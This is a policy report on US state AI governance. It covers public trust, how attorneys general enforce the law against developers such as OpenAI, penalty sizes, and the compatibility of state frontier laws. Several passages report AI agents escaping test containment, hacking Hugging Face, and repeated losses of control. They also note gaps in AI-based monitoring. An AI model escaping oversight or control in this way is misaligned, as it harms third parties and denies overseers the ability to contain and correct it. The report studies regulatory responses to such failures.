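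If the state put its own name on the national guide and 60% of people still followed it, the guide would prevent 60 mistakes. Local trust is therefore a reason to have states deliver guidance, but a weak reason to have each state write the technical content. A serious error in a trusted guide would also do more damage, because more people would follow it.

### How dependable local trust is

Partisanship may explain part of the states' lead. Gallup points out that Republican-led and Democratic-led states largely offset each other in national averages, and that Republicans in California probably trust their state much less than Democrats there do. A large minority of a state's residents could therefore distrust a state office just as supporters of the party out of power distrust a federal agency.

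State control would still have some advantage if trust depended entirely on party. Suppose one state is 60% Democratic, another of equal size is 60% Republican, and each state's majority party governs it. Then 60% of people live under a state government they prefer, but only 50% prefer the national government. In Gallup's averages for this decade, 71% of the president's supporters and 18% of the opposing party trust the federal government on domestic problems. Applying those rates to both levels gives about 50% trust in the states and 45% in the national government. That five-point gap is much smaller than the 17-point gap in the polls, so partisanship alone probably doesn't explain the states' lead.

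Unfamiliarity could explain some of the rest. In a 2018 Johns Hopkins University survey, fewer than 20% of people could name their state legislators and about a third couldn't name their governor. People who know little about a government may have had few reasons to distrust it, and their trust might not survive a well-publicised failure. Supporters of devolution can reply that people deal with state and local services every week, even if they don't know who runs them. Both could be true, but local government's reputation is not secure. *Rebuilding Democratic Legitimacy From the Ground Up* (Ritter and Lall, 2026) found that Americans see democracy faltering locally as well as nationally.

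Bad performance may also discourage people from reporting problems. A 2016 study by Matthew Desmond, Andrew Papachristos and David Kirk estimated that Milwaukee residents made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls, a drop of 17%, in the year after a newspaper revealed in 2005 that off-duty police officers had beaten a man named Frank Jude. Michael Zoorob argued in 2020 that an outlier in the data had produced this result. The risk is still worth planning for, so an AI office that invites reports should answer them. People who hear nothing back have little reason to report again.

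Governments that are close to residents are also close to powerful employers. Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several large companies, adopted pollution controls in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel dominated, waited until 1962. Crenson concluded that U.S. Steel's reputation for power helped keep pollution off Gary's agenda without much open lobbying. A state whose largest employer is a hospital chain might similarly hesitate to tell patients that they can refuse an AI scribe, even if it weren't competing with other states for employers.

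Large companies can capture federal agencies too, and most states have a more varied economy than Gary had. But a shared national text would make quiet omissions easier to spot. The state could publish everything it removed from the national version and explain why, so that a nurse or journalist could see whether the hospital chain had got its way.

### What a local office can know

Some AI failures take local knowledge to recognise. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to answer questions from businesses. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told landlords they could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, and shops that they could refuse cash. City law forbids both, but no general federal law does. A national tester using a list of federal rules could have marked both answers as correct.

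The case also shows that local knowledge doesn't automatically reach the people in charge. The city had experts on housing and consumer law, but journalists exposed the errors. The city then kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings. A state office should ask the officials who enforce each law to write test questions before an agency launches a chatbot. Ten questions from each of eight departments would give the office 80 tests that no national body is likely to have, and the people writing them would not need to know how a language model works.

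## Enforcing the law against companies with more expertise than the state

To enforce the law against an AI developer, a state attorney general (AG) has to prove that the company broke it. The developer often built the model, holds the records and employs far more specialists than the state does. A small office can reduce this disadvantage by borrowing expertise and choosing claims that don't depend on disputed engineering.

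### From a tip to a monitored settlement

| Stage | What a small office usually lacks | What it can borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint or tip | Someone who can tell a serious failure from a glitch | Watchdogs' published analyses and alerts from other states |
| Subpoena | Knowledge of which logs and test records exist | Another state's subpoena, or a former AI company employee |
| Technical analysis | Access to the model and people who can read its logs | A university, CAISI or a published outside investigation |
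| Negotiation or suit | Lawyers who are free for several years | Other states' lawyers, or a private firm |
| Remedy | The ability to write an order that engineers can follow | Earlier settlements and the developer's own safety framework |
| Monitoring | Staff to check compliance for years | An independent monitor, paid by the company |

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California's SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. That is an awkward gap in what Ziosi and colleagues call a "trust but verify" law, under which companies design their own precautions and public bodies check their claims. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but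 legislators removed the requirement to reduce opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

A state's lack of expertise probably does the most damage when it drafts subpoenas, because a company can answer a vague request with uninformative documents. If the state asks for "all records about AI safety", the company could send blog posts. A better request might ask for every alert since May 1 about an agent reaching the internet without permission, and when an employee first read each one. A former safety engineer could help draft that request in a few days, at far less cost than a permanent post.

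An AG's office can start its technical analysis with what others have published. Mission Local notes that OpenAI and a group of outside investigators published the details of the Hugging Face break-in, which any AG can read for free. But outside investigators usually see only what the company agrees to show them. Hirst and Hossain report in *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps* that California's AG also plans to hire its own AI expert and "investigative technologists".

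Private law firms can supply states with lawyers in return for a share of the money recovered, as several did in the 1990s lawsuits against tobacco companies. This arrangement is poorly suited to a law with a maximum penalty of $1 million, because a firm taking a quarter would receive at most $250,000, which might not cover the expert witnesses' fees.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The largest test so far is California's case over the Hugging Face break-in. The state announced a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

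The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two laws in its caption, including the state's public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with rights the whole public shares. Blocking a road and polluting a river are classic examples. California argues that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and so endangered anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer.

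The other is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company had for weeks ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53. The state could still invoke it indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which resembles a claim under SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their published frameworks.

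California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. The company told the AG's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the complaint it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says the answers to its subpoenas consisted of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, even an office with California's resources could not get the records it wanted with subpoenas alone. Now that California has sued, OpenAI must answer the state's requests for evidence or persuade a judge that it shouldn't have to.

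*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, penalties of $2,500 per violation, and disgorgement, which would make OpenAI hand over money it gained from the alleged violations. Eight lawyers besides Attorney General Rob Bonta put their names to the complaint, probably more than some small states have for all their consumer protection work.

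OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company would keep working with the AG's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The complaint about fairness has some basis, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins and this suit names neither. However, Bonta had said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic too (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). The argument is also a weak legal defence against the deception claim, because other companies' failures have no bearing on whether OpenAI's own assurances were true.

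California's lawsuit against OpenAI has barely begun, and the state has not yet proved any of its allegations. The latest development reported in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) is a November 22 newsletter in which Attorney General Bonta defended the suit.

### The disputed breaches of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by the way it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework called for extra safeguards to prevent such models from doing things like deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said the company had released the model without those safeguards.

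OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only when a high cyber risk came with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that the model lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on substitute tests and internal experts.

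Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous. A court could settle whether it was ambiguous by reading the document. But if OpenAI won that argument, the state would have to show that the model had long-range autonomy, using a better test than its developer's. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The Midas Project's second set of allegations, made in September, is much easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a new framework in which it promised to rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such ratings for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under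 an older framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control.

A lawyer with no technical training can see whether a document contains a rating. A small office that wants to enforce a law like SB 53 should therefore begin with missing documents and missed deadlines. It should leave disputes about a model's capabilities to a state or group of states with its own experts.

### What general law could reach

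California's general laws avoid several of SB 53's limits. The state doesn't need to show that the break-in was a critical safety incident. It can compare what OpenAI told the public about its tests with what then happened, and judges routinely handle that kind of comparison. The state also doesn't have to prove that a particular customer believed the statement or lost money.

Nuisance suits allow broader remedies than SB 53's penalty section, which provides for fines on large developers. A judge in a nuisance case can order a company to change how it works.

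SB 53 may still have made deception cases easier to bring, because it requires developers to publish promises about safety, and a deception claim requires a promise to compare with the company's conduct. California's law on disclosing training data depends on general law even more directly. It has no enforcement provision of its own, so the Institute for Law & AI expects the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

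This may be the most useful lesson of the California case for states with no frontier AI law. Every state has a consumer protection law, and on June 1, 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier used his state's law to sue OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the suit makes ten claims, including public nuisance, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. His office also wants the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

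Other general laws can give a state influence before anything goes wrong. When OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, wanted to restructure, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both offices reviewed the plan, and Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that they wrote jointly to OpenAI's board about the safety of young users. After an 18-month investigation, California Attorney General Bonta announced concessions that included a commitment to prioritise safety, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Delaware, with only about a million people, had influence because OpenAI is incorporated there, an advantage few other small states will have.

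General law is also less predictable. Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends beyond its traditional uses, such as keeping roads and rivers clear. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that the state had stretched the law too far. California's courts have been more receptive. A group of California cities and counties won a nuisance case against former makers of lead paint. But they sued in 2000 and didn't reach the final $305 million settlement until 2019, and an AI developer could release dozens of models in that time.

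### Joint investigations and shared staff

States can divide the work of a case. In a typical joint investigation, a few offices draft the subpoenas, read the documents and negotiate, while the others sign a confidentiality agreement, comment on drafts and join the settlement. A small state can get most of the benefit from a few days of one lawyer's work.

Fifteen states jointly wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, demanding that it preserve all relevant records, protect employees who report wrongdoing and stop the kind of testing that had led to the break-in until it could show the testing was safe. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, lists the members, which range from Texas and Florida to Alaska and Montana.

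OpenAI could legally ignore the letter's demand to stop testing, because the letter is not a court order. The demand about records has more force, because a court can punish a company that destroys evidence once it has reason to expect a lawsuit. Sending that demand also costs a state almost nothing and protects the evidence until someone can afford to examine it. Technical mistakes could weaken later steps, though. Pennsylvania's announcement says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but the model had escaped from a test. If the state made an error like that in a court filing, the company's lawyers would quickly use it against the state.

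All fifteen attorneys general are Republicans, and Bonta, a Democrat, sued without them. Paul Nolette, a political scientist who tracks these cases, has found that joint actions against companies usually include attorneys general from both parties, unlike those against the federal government. With the states split over OpenAI, two groups could waste effort by demanding and studying the same logs separately. They could share one technical expert even if they want different remedies.

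Privacy regulators have a more permanent arrangement. In April 2025, eight regulators from seven states, including California, Colorado and Indiana, formed the Consortium of Privacy Regulators to share expertise and resources and coordinate investigations. That September, California, Colorado and Connecticut began jointly checking whether businesses honour browser signals that opt people out of the sale of their data.

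States could agree to lend each other AI specialists, so that one state's technologist could examine a company's logs for a neighbour's case. The agreement should settle in advance who pays the technologist's salary, whose confidentiality rules apply and which state gets priority when both need help. The arrangement only helps if at least one member state has specialists to lend.

### Who leads, who follows and who gets paid

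A joint case gives every state a reason to let others do the work. Suppose five states split the $2 million cost of an investigation, and the resulting order protects residents of forty states. Each of the five pays $400,000, and the other thirty-five get the same protection for free. In *Class Action Squared* (2020), the law professor Elysa Dishman compared states that follow others' lead to members of a class action, who depend on lawyers they can't closely supervise. The leading states choose what to investigate and when to settle, so a state that contributes nothing has little say in either decision.

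Settlements sometimes pay extra to the states that led the case, but the amount is usually modest. The 1998 tobacco settlement promised 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, which they divided mostly according to the health costs of smoking. About $8.6 billion of that, or 4%, went into a separate fund that paid states for their contribution to the litigation.

Google's 2022 settlement with forty states over location tracking shows that a small state can lead a multistate case. Nebraska, which has about 2 million people, ran the case with Oregon. Oregon received about $14.8 million of the $391.5 million total and Nebraska about $11.9 million, compared with an average of $9.8 million per state. But states that sued Google separately over similar conduct often got more. Arizona received $85 million after more than two years of litigation, and Washington State received $39.9 million.

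A state with strong lawyers has a financial reason to leave the group, so small states could lose the members they need most. A fair agreement would repay the leaders' costs before dividing the rest of the money. It would also let each follower see the main evidence before deciding whether to sign.

### The attorneys general's AI task force

AGs also meet through the Attorney General Alliance, which set up an AI task force in late 2025 led by Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's Democratic AG, and Derek Brown, Utah's Republican AG. The law firm Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force* lists three purposes: keeping AGs informed about the technology, developing basic safeguards for the industry, and giving AGs a standing forum to coordinate.

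OpenAI and Microsoft are partners in the task force. This could be the easiest way for a small office to speak to people who understand the models. It also lets a company help write the safeguards by which attorneys general later judge it. The company might learn which questions worry them, and officials who meet its staff regularly may become slower to suspect it, as happened between the EPA and Michigan over Flint's water.

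The partnership hasn't stopped members from confronting OpenAI. Brown signed the fifteen-state letter while the company was a partner in the task force he helps to lead. The greater risk is probably to the safeguards, where a company's influence would be harder to see. The task force could limit that influence by publishing each company's suggestions, asking independent researchers to comment on them and not discussing possible cases in meetings that companies attend.

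### What a $1 million penalty costs a developer

SB 53 scales its penalties to how serious the violation is, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so many penalties may fall below the $1 million maximum. Even the maximum is small for a large company, as the table shows.

| Developer's yearly revenue | $1 million as a share of it | Time the company takes to earn $1 million |
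|---|---|---|
| $500 million, the threshold for a large developer | 0.2% | 17.5 hours |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| $50 billion | 0.002% | 10.5 minutes |

An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, where the same $1 million penalty would have been 1% of revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in the $3 million maximum for repeat violations in New York and Illinois in about half an hour. Under the EU's AI Act, that company could be fined up to 3% of its revenue, or $1.5 billion.

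A fine deters a company only if breaking the law costs more, on average, than obeying it. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and a company that skips it has a one in five chance of paying a penalty. The penalty would have to exceed $50 million for the precaution to be cheaper.

The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. The three releases in the Midas Project's September complaint might count as three violations, for a maximum of $3 million. If the four ratings missing from each release counted separately, there would be twelve violations and a maximum of $12 million.

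How a court counts violations could also decide how much California can win under the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would be at most $200,000, less than for a single serious breach of SB 53. If it instead counted each of 100,000 Californian subscribers who had received a misleading assurance, the penalties could reach $250 million. California courts have used the second approach. In a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a judge counted Johnson & Johnson's brochures and other communications individually and set penalties of about $344 million, which an appeal court reduced to $302 million in 2022.

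### Orders, disclosure and reputation

An order to change how a company tests its models could cost the company far more than a fine. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose about $208 million if an injunction delayed its next model by a month and reduced that month's revenue by 5%. The company would fight the order hard, and a judge would be reluctant to halt valuable research just because a state's lawyers thought it dangerous.

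Wording an order also requires expertise. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. An order that only required "monitoring" might therefore change nothing. A more useful one could require the company to cut a test off from the internet as soon as an agent escapes, and to have an employee read the alert within an hour.

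The Federal Trade Commission's experience with Facebook shows how monitoring can fail after a settlement. Its 2012 order required the company to hire an outside assessor to check its privacy practices every two years. The assessor approved them in 2017, although the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already obtained data on tens of millions of users. The order was still valuable because breaking it exposed Facebook to much larger penalties, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue. A state settling with an AI developer should require a large fixed payment for each later breach and choose the monitor itself, even if the company pays for the monitoring.

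The complaint in California has already disclosed to the public that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, a figure the state's incident-reporting system had not produced. Customers, insurers and other possible victims can act on that information without waiting for a verdict. It is much less clear whether the bad publicity will hurt OpenAI enough to change its behaviour, since people may keep using a product they like and rival companies have had similar incidents.

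Publicity can also discourage companies from being candid. OpenAI itself gave the state that figure, which now appears near the beginning of a lawsuit against the company. Another developer might volunteer less. An AG could reduce this risk by promising lower penalties to companies that report incidents promptly and in full, as the FAA does for pilots, while still pursuing those that wait for a subpoena.

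## Keeping fifty sets of rules compatible

An AI company that settles with one attorney general still has to satisfy the others, whose laws may differ. Technology companies and the White House call this problem fragmentation and want Congress to solve it with a single federal rule. The number of state bills, which they often cite to show how bad the problem is, is a poor measure because a company may find fifty nearly identical laws easier to follow than two that conflict.

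### What fragmentation costs

State laws conflict when obeying one means breaking another. They duplicate each other when a company has to do the same job several times, such as filing one report with four offices. They leave a gap when a harm falls outside every state's law, or when each state assumes that another is handling it. Companies tend to complain mostly about conflicts and duplication because those cost them money, whereas gaps leave residents unprotected.

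Many differences cause little trouble because a company can follow the strictest rule everywhere. New York, for example, requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, meaning realistic AI-generated people who don't exist. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes a similar bill that California's legislature passed. The California bill covers audio-only advertisements, which New York's law excludes. An advertiser could handle the difference by labelling its radio advertisements in both states.

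The cost of complying with fifty state laws depends on how much work a company can reuse. Suppose it spends $100,000 to comply with one state's law and $5,000 to adapt that work for each further state. The total is then $345,000. If it could reuse nothing, the total would be $5 million, more than fourteen times as much. Even the lower figure would be 17% of yearly revenue for a start-up that earns $2 million.

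Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, says in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that inconsistency is a bigger problem than any single rule. It warns that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. In the example above, a dozen laws could cost the company between $155,000 and $1.2 million, so the number of states is a poor guide to its costs until it compares the texts of the laws.

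### How many state AI laws there are

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) keeps one of the most widely quoted trackers. The table combines NCSL's figures with those of two other trackers.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| AI bills introduced in 2025 | More than 1,000 |
| AI bills introduced in 2026, by March 20 | More than 800 |
| AI laws enacted in 2025 | 136 or 159, depending on the tracker |
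| AI laws enacted in 2026, by July 1 | 109 |
| Laws enacted in 2025 that directly regulate AI companies | 26 |
| Comprehensive frontier safety laws, all years | 3 |

The NCSL figures for introduced bills come from Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Only some of those bills concern companies. NCSL counted 589 bills aimed at the private sector in 2025, up from 86 in 2023, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found that the most common theme in 2025 was how governments manage their own AI, with 223 bills.

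The count of 159 enacted laws and the count for the first half of 2026 both come from New York University researchers writing for Tech Policy Press. By the same date in 2025, states had enacted 121 laws. The number of states involved fell further, from 39 to 29, though some legislatures were still in session. Totals differ between trackers because they define "AI law" differently. Totals can also differ within one tracker. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* puts the number of bills introduced in 2025 at 1,200, but an earlier MultiState analysis counted 1,136.

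In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) used that earlier analysis to answer David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who had cited 1,200 bills as evidence that fifty states were going in fifty directions. Hayden points out that states enacted only 136 of the 1,136 bills from 2025, and that only 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies. He also examined 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that just 33, from 12 states, had rules specifically for developers or for businesses using AI. Another 43 were budget laws. Virginia's, for example, funded proposals on using AI in its Department of Motor Vehicles, yet it counts the same as New York's RAISE Act in a simple tally.

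Hayden works for the Institute for Family Studies, which wants states to keep their child safety laws. His low count doesn't prove that the cost is low, because a single demanding law can change how a company operates nationwide. But he is right that most of the bills in these totals place no duties on AI companies.

Fragmentation looks most likely to become expensive in chatbot regulation. Legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) calls the resulting landscape "increasingly fragmented". Most of the new laws build on California's and New York's 2025 laws, which require warnings that a chatbot isn't human and precautions against self-harm. Republican-backed bills more often add strict age checks and parental controls. In September, California added independent child safety audits, which no other state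 requires, and default limits on how long a child can chat.

Even California's unusual time limits create no conflict, because a company could apply them in every state and accept somewhat lower usage. Age checks are harder to make uniform. If one state required proof of identity and another barred companies from asking for it, a company would have to find out where each user lived.

### Estimates of what companies pay

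In December 2025, S&P Global (2025) reported the largest published figure, an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) that a ten-year pause on state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion. The estimate combines savings from lower prices on the government's own purchases with extra tax revenue from an AI productivity boom, and doesn't measure compliance costs. It therefore depends heavily on how much growth the CCIA assumes state laws would prevent. The CCIA is a trade group for technology companies, and its members would gain from the pause.

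CCIA (2026) released a review of state AI legislation and warned that inconsistent rules can raise compliance costs, but its announcement gave no figure.

In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include large technology companies, estimated that fifty state privacy laws could cost businesses outside the states that passed them more than $1 trillion over ten years. The foundation scaled up estimates of the cost of existing laws as if every state had passed one. This method makes little allowance for companies reusing compliance work across states, and such reuse was the main reason for the difference between $345,000 and $5 million in the earlier example.

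California's Department of Justice had less reason to exaggerate when it commissioned a study of the state's privacy act in 2019. The consultants assumed an initial cost for each size of company, from $50,000 for the smallest to $2 million for the largest, and multiplied by the number of companies covered to get a total of about $55 billion. But that is the cost of complying with one privacy law, and a federal law with the same requirements would have cost much the same.

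None of these studies isolates the extra cost of differences between state AI laws. A planner could get a rough figure by asking twenty companies how many hours they spent on each difference. The sample should include small companies, which have no compliance department to handle the work.

### What happened with data breach laws

Data breach notification laws offer better evidence because states have had them for more than twenty years. These laws require a company to tell people when someone may have stolen their personal data. California passed the first one, which took effect in 2003. Other states copied and altered it, and Alabama became the last state to pass one in 2018. Congress considered national versions throughout this period but never passed a general one.

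State breach-notification laws differ on several points. Some require a notice whenever an outsider obtains the data, and others only if harm is likely. Some cover fingerprints and medical records. Deadlines range from 30 days to a general instruction not to delay. California requires a company to describe the breach in its letter, but Massachusetts forbids describing the nature of the breach in letters to residents. Companies therefore send Massachusetts residents a separate letter, which is a minor inconvenience.

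In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. It first notified about 35,000 Californians, the only people entitled to notice under a state law. It later notified roughly 110,000 more people in other states. California's law had helped them too, but only because the news got out and attorneys general in other states objected.

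Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti studied the laws' effect in their 2011 paper *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* They used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and compared states before and after each adopted a law. They found that adoption reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version, with fewer years of data, had put the reduction at just under 2%.

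The effect is modest, and complaints are an imperfect measure because many victims never trace the crime to its source. The estimate could also be too low. When companies followed ChoicePoint's example and notified people everywhere, residents of states without a law benefited too, which would have narrowed the measured difference between states. The paper does show that inconsistent state laws can do some good, but it can't show whether fragmentation made them less effective, because it didn't compare them with a uniform national law.

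### How far the frontier laws match

The frontier laws are much closer to one another than the breach laws are. New York replaced parts of its RAISE Act to match California's text, and Illinois built on both. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York and California now have identical requirements for safety frameworks and for the reports due with each new model, and the same definition of catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly adopted the same ten topics for the framework, including cybersecurity and the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company.

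| Duty of a large developer | Can one version serve all three states? | What the company must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Publish it and follow it |
| Report with each new model | Yes | Publish it by the release date |
| Summaries of internal risk assessments | Probably | Send them to three agencies, normally every three months |
| Incident report | Yes, if it meets the shortest deadline | Send it to four offices |
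| Disclosure statement about owners and contacts | Nearly | File in New York every two years and in Illinois every year, and pay both states' fees; California requires none |
| Independent audit | Only Illinois requires one | Hire an auditor each year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes, by using the strictest terms | Tell employees in California and Illinois about their rights |

A developer can therefore publish one framework that satisfies all three states, and one document for each new model that does the same. The remaining requirements mostly concern filing. The two disclosure statements require almost the same facts and differ mainly in which local offices a company has to list. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) advises developers to run a single compliance programme for all three laws. The firm says all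 three include whistleblower protections, but Morrison Foerster, in a closer comparison, finds none in New York's.

OpenAI has already taken this approach. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, the company released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit all three laws.

### A national framework, or copies that will drift

Several law firms believe these laws already amount to a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized". The firms argue that no leading developer will stay out of California, New York and Illinois, and that none is likely to run a less careful safety programme for the other 47 states. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that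 aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

Those numbers also support an objection to the laws, since about four-fifths of Americans have no vote for the legislatures that set this standard. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) objects that a small number of states could write national rules. That is a fair complaint about who decides, but it is hard to reconcile with the same coalition's warning about fragmentation, because companies don't face fifty standards if a few states are setting one for everyone.

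A more practical objection is that states will interpret the same text differently unless someone coordinates them. California, New York and Illinois each have their own agency, attorney general and courts, and the laws contain many phrases that reasonable officials could read differently. For example, a developer must publish a new report when it has "substantially modified" a model, but Crowell & Moring note that Illinois never defines the term, so one office might require a report for a routine update when another would not.

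The dispute over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex shows how states could read the same document differently. If that framework had been in force under all three laws, California's attorney general could have accepted OpenAI's reading while New York's rejected it. A company saves work by using one document everywhere, but a single mistake could then put it in violation of all three laws.

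Legislators and agencies can also make similar state laws diverge. New York's office can add reporting and publication duties by regulation. California's governor has received proposals to widen incident reporting and let the state shut down a model. If California adopted them, New York and Illinois would not automatically do the same. The breach laws diverged in this way, although they were all based on California's statute.

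There is already some confusion about what the state laws say. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the three laws an emerging patchwork. They report that New York counts a risk as catastrophic only above 100 deaths or injuries, and covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Both figures appear to come from the version of the law that New York replaced. A small state that borrows the text could also miss an amendment, as these specialist lawyers seem to have done.

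Disagreements will probably become more frequent as the laws cover more companies. Only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in July 2026, but Crowell & Moring cite forecasts of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Tools for keeping rules aligned

| Tool | Who has to agree | Likely time | What a state with few specialists gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | Each legislature, or the agencies for guidance | Months to two years | Text it can copy |
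| Accepting another government's filing | The accepting state | One legislative session | Reports that a stronger office has already checked |
| Interstate compact | Every member's legislature, and sometimes Congress | Several years | A vote in a joint agency |
| Shared standard-setter | The regulators who join | A few years to build | Standards, training and outside review |

Common definitions work best with common explanations. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales and many other business deals. Its drafters published official comments explaining each section, and judges often consult other states' decisions on it. The three frontier offices could do something similar without new legislation by jointly publishing a dozen worked examples of what is and isn't a critical safety incident. They would also have to update the examples together to keep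 them from diverging too.

A state can remove duplication more directly by accepting a filing made to another government. New York already accepts approved federal rules this way, but only for incident reporting, while Illinois does so for its whole act. Neither law lets the state's agency accept a report filed in California, so each legislature would have to amend its law to allow that.

Audits are a promising place to start. TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, told Illinois legislators that auditors would make subjective judgements without national standards or certification. California will certify auditing organisations under SB 813. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but doesn't say who should check it, so its officials could treat California certification as good evidence. They would still need to confirm that the certification process tests knowledge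 of frontier models.

An interstate compact is a contract between states that each legislature enacts as law. It is harder to abandon than a promise between agencies, and it can create a joint body with real power. Since 2007, an insurance compact has let life insurers file many products once with a joint commission instead of in each state. More than forty states have joined, but California and New York have not. If they also stayed out of an AI compact, it would lack the two states with the most experience and much of the market.

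A compact can also conflict with a state's constitution. In *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020), an insurer relied on the compact's rule that a policy may exclude suicide for two years, but a Colorado statute limited the exclusion to one. Colorado's Supreme Court decided that the legislature could not give the compact's commission power to override a state statute. An AI compact would face the same risk whenever its standards differed from a member state's law. It might also need Congress's consent if it increased the states' power and reduced the federal government's, and the current administration would probably argue that it did.

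### What insurance regulators built

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) is the most developed example of states setting standards together. Congress left most insurance regulation to the states in 1945, and the NAIC's members are the states' chief insurance regulators. It drafts model laws, trains examiners and runs shared databases, funded largely by fees that insurers pay for its services. A committee of regulators also reviews insurers of national importance and questions the home state's regulator if its oversight seems too lax.

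The association began accrediting state insurance departments around 1990, after several large insurers had failed and members of Congress were considering a federal takeover. To earn accreditation, a state must adopt key solvency laws, which keep insurers able to pay claims, and show that its department has enough qualified staff and examines insurers properly. An outside team reviews each department every five years, with lighter checks in between.

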